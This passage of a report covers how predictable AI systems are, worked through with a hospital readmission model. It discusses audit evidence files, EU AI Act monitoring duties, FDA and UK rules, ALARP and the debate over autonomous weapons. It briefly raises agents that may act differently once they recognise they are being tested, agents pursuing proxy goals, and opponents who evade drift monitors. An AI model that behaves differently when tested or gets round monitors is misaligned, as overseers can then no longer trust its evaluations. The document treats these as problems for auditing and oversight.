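Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that learns only that something about certain variables has changed, without learning how. They prove that the agent's preference between any two decisions could then take any value from −1 to 1, so an observer cannot rule out any decision, even with perfect records of the agent's past behaviour.

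The theorem does not predict that agents will behave erratically. It covers the worst case, in which the observer knows nothing about the shift and can't examine or try out the agent. Bellot and colleagues also show what makes an agent more predictable:

- **A known change to a common condition.** If 90% of patients had high blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked as before, treatment 1's advantage would be 0.45 ± 0.1. That is always positive, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.
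- **Experience of several environments.** If the agent has also learned the effects of its decisions elsewhere, and the observer has the data, fewer internal models fit.
- **Data about the new cases.** It can help to know how common each kind of patient is now, if the agent knows it too. In the example, a rise in high blood pressure from 40% to 90% of patients still leaves both treatments possible.
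- **Knowledge of causes.** If the observer and the agent know that no hidden factor links blood pressure to recovery once they account for some recorded variable, the range narrows.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the agent's internal model may be slightly wrong about the original environment, the lower limit in the example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent pursues a substitute for recovery that matches it in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the limit is −0.64. If there is no known link between the substitute and recovery, the limit is −1, and past behaviour again does not rule out any outcome.

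These results concern which decision an agent will make, so they directly limit operational predictability. They also limit technical predictability, because nobody can predict how often an agent will be right without some idea of what it will do. The hospital can reduce the problem by testing the agent on simulated patients who take the second drug and watching which treatment it chooses, provided the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

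## Using the evidence in audits, regulation and military review

The hospital's staff can run most of these tests, but other people also have to judge the results. A regulator decides whether a company may go on selling a model, and military reviewers decide whether a unit may use a new system. They work mostly from records that the operator or supplier gives them, and operators and suppliers usually want the system approved.

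### The evidence file

A reviewer should ask for six kinds of record:

| Record | What the hospital should provide | How the reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Model version, patient mix, accuracy by group, conditions of use and tolerance | Confirm that the files date from before release |
| Monitoring plan | The measures, how often staff calculate them, the alarm limits and who responds | Compare the plan with what staff did |
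| Labelled audits | Every checked case, its label and how staff chose it | Relabel a random sample |
| Alarm history | Every alarm with its date, including false ones | Compare the number of alarms with what chance would produce |
| Responses | What staff did after each alarm, and accuracy afterwards | Follow a few alarms from start to finish |
| Untested conditions | Patients, wards and events that the evidence does not cover | Compare the list with recent cases |

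The dates matter because people can choose a standard to fit a result they already know. If the hospital learns that its model is right 89.5% of the time and then sets a tolerance of 89%, the model passes. The hospital can avoid suspicion of doing this by giving a dated copy of the baseline and tolerance to someone outside the hospital before release.

The clerks' labels need checking too. If a reviewer rechecks 100 of them and finds no mistakes, up to 3% of all the labels could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Mistakes at that rate could hide a three-point fall in accuracy, which is more than the hospital's margin. Rechecking 300 labels without finding a mistake lowers the limit to 1%.

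A long period without alarms can be a bad sign. With a monthly limit of 90.6%, chance alone should set off the hospital's alarm about once every 20 months. Five years without an alarm would happen only about 5% of the time, so the reviewer should ask whether someone switched the monitor off or moved the limit. The reviewer can also run the monitor on old labelled records in which half the patients belong to group B and see whether the alarm goes off.

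Untested conditions are the hardest item to document. The list will always be incomplete because developers cannot test a modern machine learning model under every condition (*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon system trained on images from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If engineers keep tuning it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images. A reviewer should therefore ask where both the training data and the test cases came from.

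A supplier may own much of the file. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) considers how security agencies can evaluate systems that industry has designed at least in part. The agencies need industry's help because government lacks the skills and budget to keep pace alone. The contract should give the agency access to the baseline and update records, since the agency will have little bargaining power after it has paid.

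The file can also matter in court. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, explain that a victim who sues for negligence has to prove fault, which can include negligent monitoring. The file would help either an injured patient or the hospital, depending on whether it showed ignored alarms or prompt responses. Product liability, as they describe it, concerned defects present when the product went on the market. A model that was right 92% of the time at release and fell to 88% only after home visits began may have had no such defect.

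Even an expert with the documentation, training data and logs may struggle to prove what caused the harm, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues want the law to ease the burden of proof on victims. The EU has since revised its product liability rules to cover software explicitly and let courts presume a defect in some circumstances. The revised rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

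### Rules for civilian systems

The European Union's AI Act comes close to making technical predictability a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*). Providers, who develop a system or have it developed, must also declare its accuracy and the measures they used (activeMind.legal, *Article 15*). But the article sets no minimum figure. If a provider declares 92% accuracy and the system falls to 90%, lawyers could argue about whether it still performs "consistently". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

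Article 72 covers monitoring after release. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still complies with requirements such as those in Article 15. They must base this monitoring on a written plan. The article does not mention drift, so a provider that measured accuracy well but never checked whether inputs had changed could probably comply. That provider would detect the effect of the neighbouring hospital's closure only when the labels arrived a month later.

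The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, usually holds the labels. Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide data. However, Article 26 separately requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider where relevant. Law-enforcement agencies don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

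- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The earlier date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so providers of stand-alone systems could have only three months to use them. Makers of medical devices may build the new duties into their existing monitoring plans if the protection is equivalent.

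Systems already on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A design change is an odd test for drift, because a frozen model can get worse without one. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply anyway, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the hospital model, a plan might allow recalibration whenever accuracy drops below 91%, provided the new version is right about at least 92% of 1,000 recent patients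 and at least 75% of those in group B.

Such a plan is optional and governs changes to the model. If a manufacturer never changes its model, the plan helps with drift only if it also includes monitoring. Rotalinti and colleagues consider these plans one way to manage drift, and offer their own risk framework as a guide for writing them.

Rotalinti and colleagues explain that UK medical-device law requires developers to provide evidence that a device performs as intended throughout its lifecycle. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stronger duties to collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents. The Information Commissioner's Office's AI guidance, last updated in 2023, is more specific about drift. It advises organisations to check for drift regularly and to document the thresholds at which they will retrain a model. The advice is for whoever decides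 how to use the personal data, which here is the hospital.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations monitor how a system behaves in use, and lists drift as a reason AI may need more frequent maintenance than other software.

| Rule or guidance | Drift monitoring | Performance measurement | Who must act | Binding? |
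|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not named | Yes | Provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Not named | Yes, for the system's lifetime | Provider, with data from deployers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US change control plan | Only if the plan includes it | Yes, for each planned change | Manufacturer | Optional, but binding on those who use it |
| UK medical-device rules | Not named | Yes | Manufacturer | Yes |
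| UK data-protection guidance | Yes | Yes | Organisation that controls the data | Advice on how to comply with the law |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Any organisation that adopts it | No |

The binding rules set requirements for performance and leave drift to voluntary guidance. Putting performance first is sensible because drift can be harmless, but it works badly when the labels needed to measure performance are late or missing.

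### Judging people and machines together

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the AI Act does not cover military AI. The military and national-security debate is therefore still largely about which principles to adopt.

Taddeo and colleagues want governments to assess teams of people and machines as well as the AI system itself. They recommend shared standards for forming these teams, procedures for auditing them, and certification of the system's predictability. They also recommend that, before deciding to use a team, an agency do a cost-benefit analysis that accounts for unforeseen outcomes and their effects on human rights and democratic values.

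A hospital example shows why the team of model and nurse matters. Suppose the model makes 80 errors on 1,000 patients, and 60 of those errors are needless flags. An experienced nurse reviews the flags and cancels half of the needless ones without cancelling any correct ones. The team then makes 50 errors and is right for 95% of patients. If she leaves and her replacement trusts every flag, the team's accuracy falls to 92%, but no indicator of the model's own performance changes.

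*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) similarly counts users' understanding of a system's limits as part of military readiness. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares the relationship between a user and an AI system to that between a handler and a working animal. It argues that some unpredictability will probably always remain because AI systems adapt to their surroundings, so people should learn to work with a system instead of merely operating it. The comparison is limited because a software update can change a system's behavior overnight, which can make a user's past experience with it a less reliable guide than a handler's years with the same dog.

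### As low as reasonably practicable

Since nobody can foresee every outcome, Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting the British safety law principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Blanchard and colleagues describe three bands of risk: unacceptable, tolerable, and so small as to be broadly acceptable. Taddeo and colleagues add that the more serious the decisions a system supports, the less risk its operators should accept.

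Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of appearing in any month, or 46% within a year. It would cause ten extra missed returns a month, and a better monitor would find it a month sooner. At £1,400 for each missed return, the expected saving is 0.46 × £14,000, or about £6,400 a year. If the monitor costs £10,000 a year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the hospital would probably still have to buy it, because £10,000 is not grossly out of proportion to £6,400.

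But the calculation depends on the 5%, and nobody can estimate the probability of an outcome that nobody has thought of. Taddeo and colleagues accept that an ALARP framework would not be enough to identify and mitigate these risks, and call for more policy, guidance and training. Blanchard and colleagues would also grade the knowledge behind each estimate by asking how relevant the data are, whether the assumptions hold and whether experts agree. An estimate of 5% based on 200 months of records would then count differently from a guess of 5%.

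### The dispute over unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards predictability as essential to the lawful use of autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes predictability from reliability, which is how often a system fails. An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attack, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will attack, when or where. The ICRC concludes that all such weapons are unpredictable to some degree, however rarely they fail. Machine learning makes them less predictable because users often cannot find out how the system reaches its output.

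In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Blanchard and colleagues quote its proposal to prohibit weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

They object that predictability is a matter of degree. No real weapon is entirely predictable, no sensible military would deploy a completely unpredictable one, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between the two. They also argue that predictability should not decide the matter alone, since a highly unpredictable component with a negligible effect might be acceptable. The ICRC's own views show the difficulty. If all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to a degree, a ban on unpredictable ones covers either all of them or only those that are not "sufficiently" predictable, and the second reading requires a definition of "sufficiently".

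A rule can set a limit on a continuous scale that has no natural boundary, as speed limits and the hospital's 90% tolerance do. But those rules have an agreed quantity to measure. The ICRC's test concerns a weapon's effects, so the weapon's accuracy is the wrong quantity for it.

Suppose a weapon mistakenly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters, and encounters an average of two an hour. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 2% over an hour and about 97% over a week. The weapon's technical predictability is the same over both periods because its error rate is constant.

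For this reason, limits on use may achieve more than a threshold for the machine. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, hold that users need "reasonable certainty about the effects" of an attack and the ability to limit them. They propose three kinds of control:

- **Controls on the weapon**, such as limits on its targets, its area and how long it operates.
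- **Controls on the surroundings**, such as using it only where there are no civilians.
- **Human supervision**, with the ability to intervene.

Militaries already relied on such limits when the ICRC wrote in 2019. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had found 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition. Most autonomous weapons defended against missiles, aircraft and similar objects, often at sea or around bases, and people supervised almost all of them in real time. The ICRC doubts that militaries could lawfully use autonomous weapons outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. Supervision is only a partial remedy, because an operator may trust the machine too much or have too little time to stop it.

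### Few labels and active opponents

Armed forces have less evidence than hospitals of how often their systems are right, because wars are rare and nobody may be able to inspect the target after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* lists further obstacles in national security, including the difficulty of collecting data, corrupted data, legal limits, classification and deception by an adversary's AI. An outside auditor may also lack clearance to see the few labels that exist.

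Exercises provide some labels, but not many. If a system correctly identifies all 60 vehicles in an exercise, its true error rate could still be about 5%, and that figure holds only for vehicles like those in the exercise.

An opponent has good reason to make the conditions a military system meets in use differ from those in its tests. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that adversaries may deceive military AI, and may use their own AI to do it. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95% of vehicles without netting and 40% of vehicles under a certain kind of netting. If 2% of the vehicles in testing have this netting, the system's overall accuracy is 93.9%. If an opponent discovers the weakness and puts the netting on 60% of its vehicles, accuracy falls to 62%.

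This is ordinary data shift, as when the neighbouring hospital closed, except that here an opponent is trying to confuse the system. An opponent looks for the cases that the system handles worst, so performance in each kind of case matters more than the average. An opponent who knows how the monitor works could also change tactics too slowly to trigger it, or trigger it so often that operators ignore it.

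*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) makes the related point that adversaries and unfamiliar field conditions can undermine assurance based on testing alone. It also notes that suspending a system, the usual response to a serious alarm, may not always be safe. The hospital can suspend its model and let ward staff take over, but some systems, particularly in crewed aircraft, may have to keep working because losing them could be catastrophic. A reviewer of such a system should also ask to see tests of its fallback mode.

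Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that existing certification procedures come from conventional weapons and offer little guidance on measures specific to AI. They also warn that systems that advise commanders may drift in ways operators cannot detect. They want AI researchers to help write the rules. They also want stricter oversight of any system that needs machine learning to work and helps decide on the use of lethal force, even when a person gives the final order.

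### Correct outputs that nobody wanted

Even a complete evidence file does not resolve Taddeo and colleagues' objection that a system can produce outputs that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseen. If the label omits something that matters, the model can do harm while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

A patient who dies at home within thirty days has not been readmitted as an emergency, so "no" is the correct output. If the hospital starts sending home ten terminally ill patients a month who want to die there, the model correctly outputs "no" for all ten, and its accuracy rises very slightly. Because the model flags none of them, no nurse calls, although these families may need a call more than anyone. Most tests on the inputs would probably miss a change that affects only ten patients in 1,000.

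Stable indicators therefore cannot establish that a system's outputs are acceptable, however long the record. (Unforeseen outputs are not always unwelcome either. Zhou and colleagues note that people sometimes use AI precisely because they hope for something original.)

The best reply is that people still have less to anticipate when measurements show that a system behaves consistently. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, accepts that the models' unpredictability may be inherent but argues that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Blanchard and colleagues add that a system's hardware and software limit what it can do.

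Both points apply well to the hospital model, which can only output yes or no. If it flags 14% of about 33 patients a day, the ward manager can expect between one and nine flags on 98 days out of 100. She doesn't know which patients will be flagged, but she can plan the nurses' shifts and concentrate on what might go wrong with either output.

The reply is weaker for an agent that can send messages, change bookings and write its own programs. Users can estimate from a 92% success rate how often the agent will finish a task, but its possible side effects are far more varied than success or failure. The reply is weaker still when an opponent is trying to create a situation that nobody tested.

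Reviewers can also look for unwanted outputs directly. Accuracy audits concentrate on errors, so a reviewer could ask doctors to read a random sample of the cases that the model got right and consider what happened to the patients. A sample of 100 would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten dying patients. The doctors would also need to know whether anyone had called the family. The hospital would have to record this separately because it is not part of the label.
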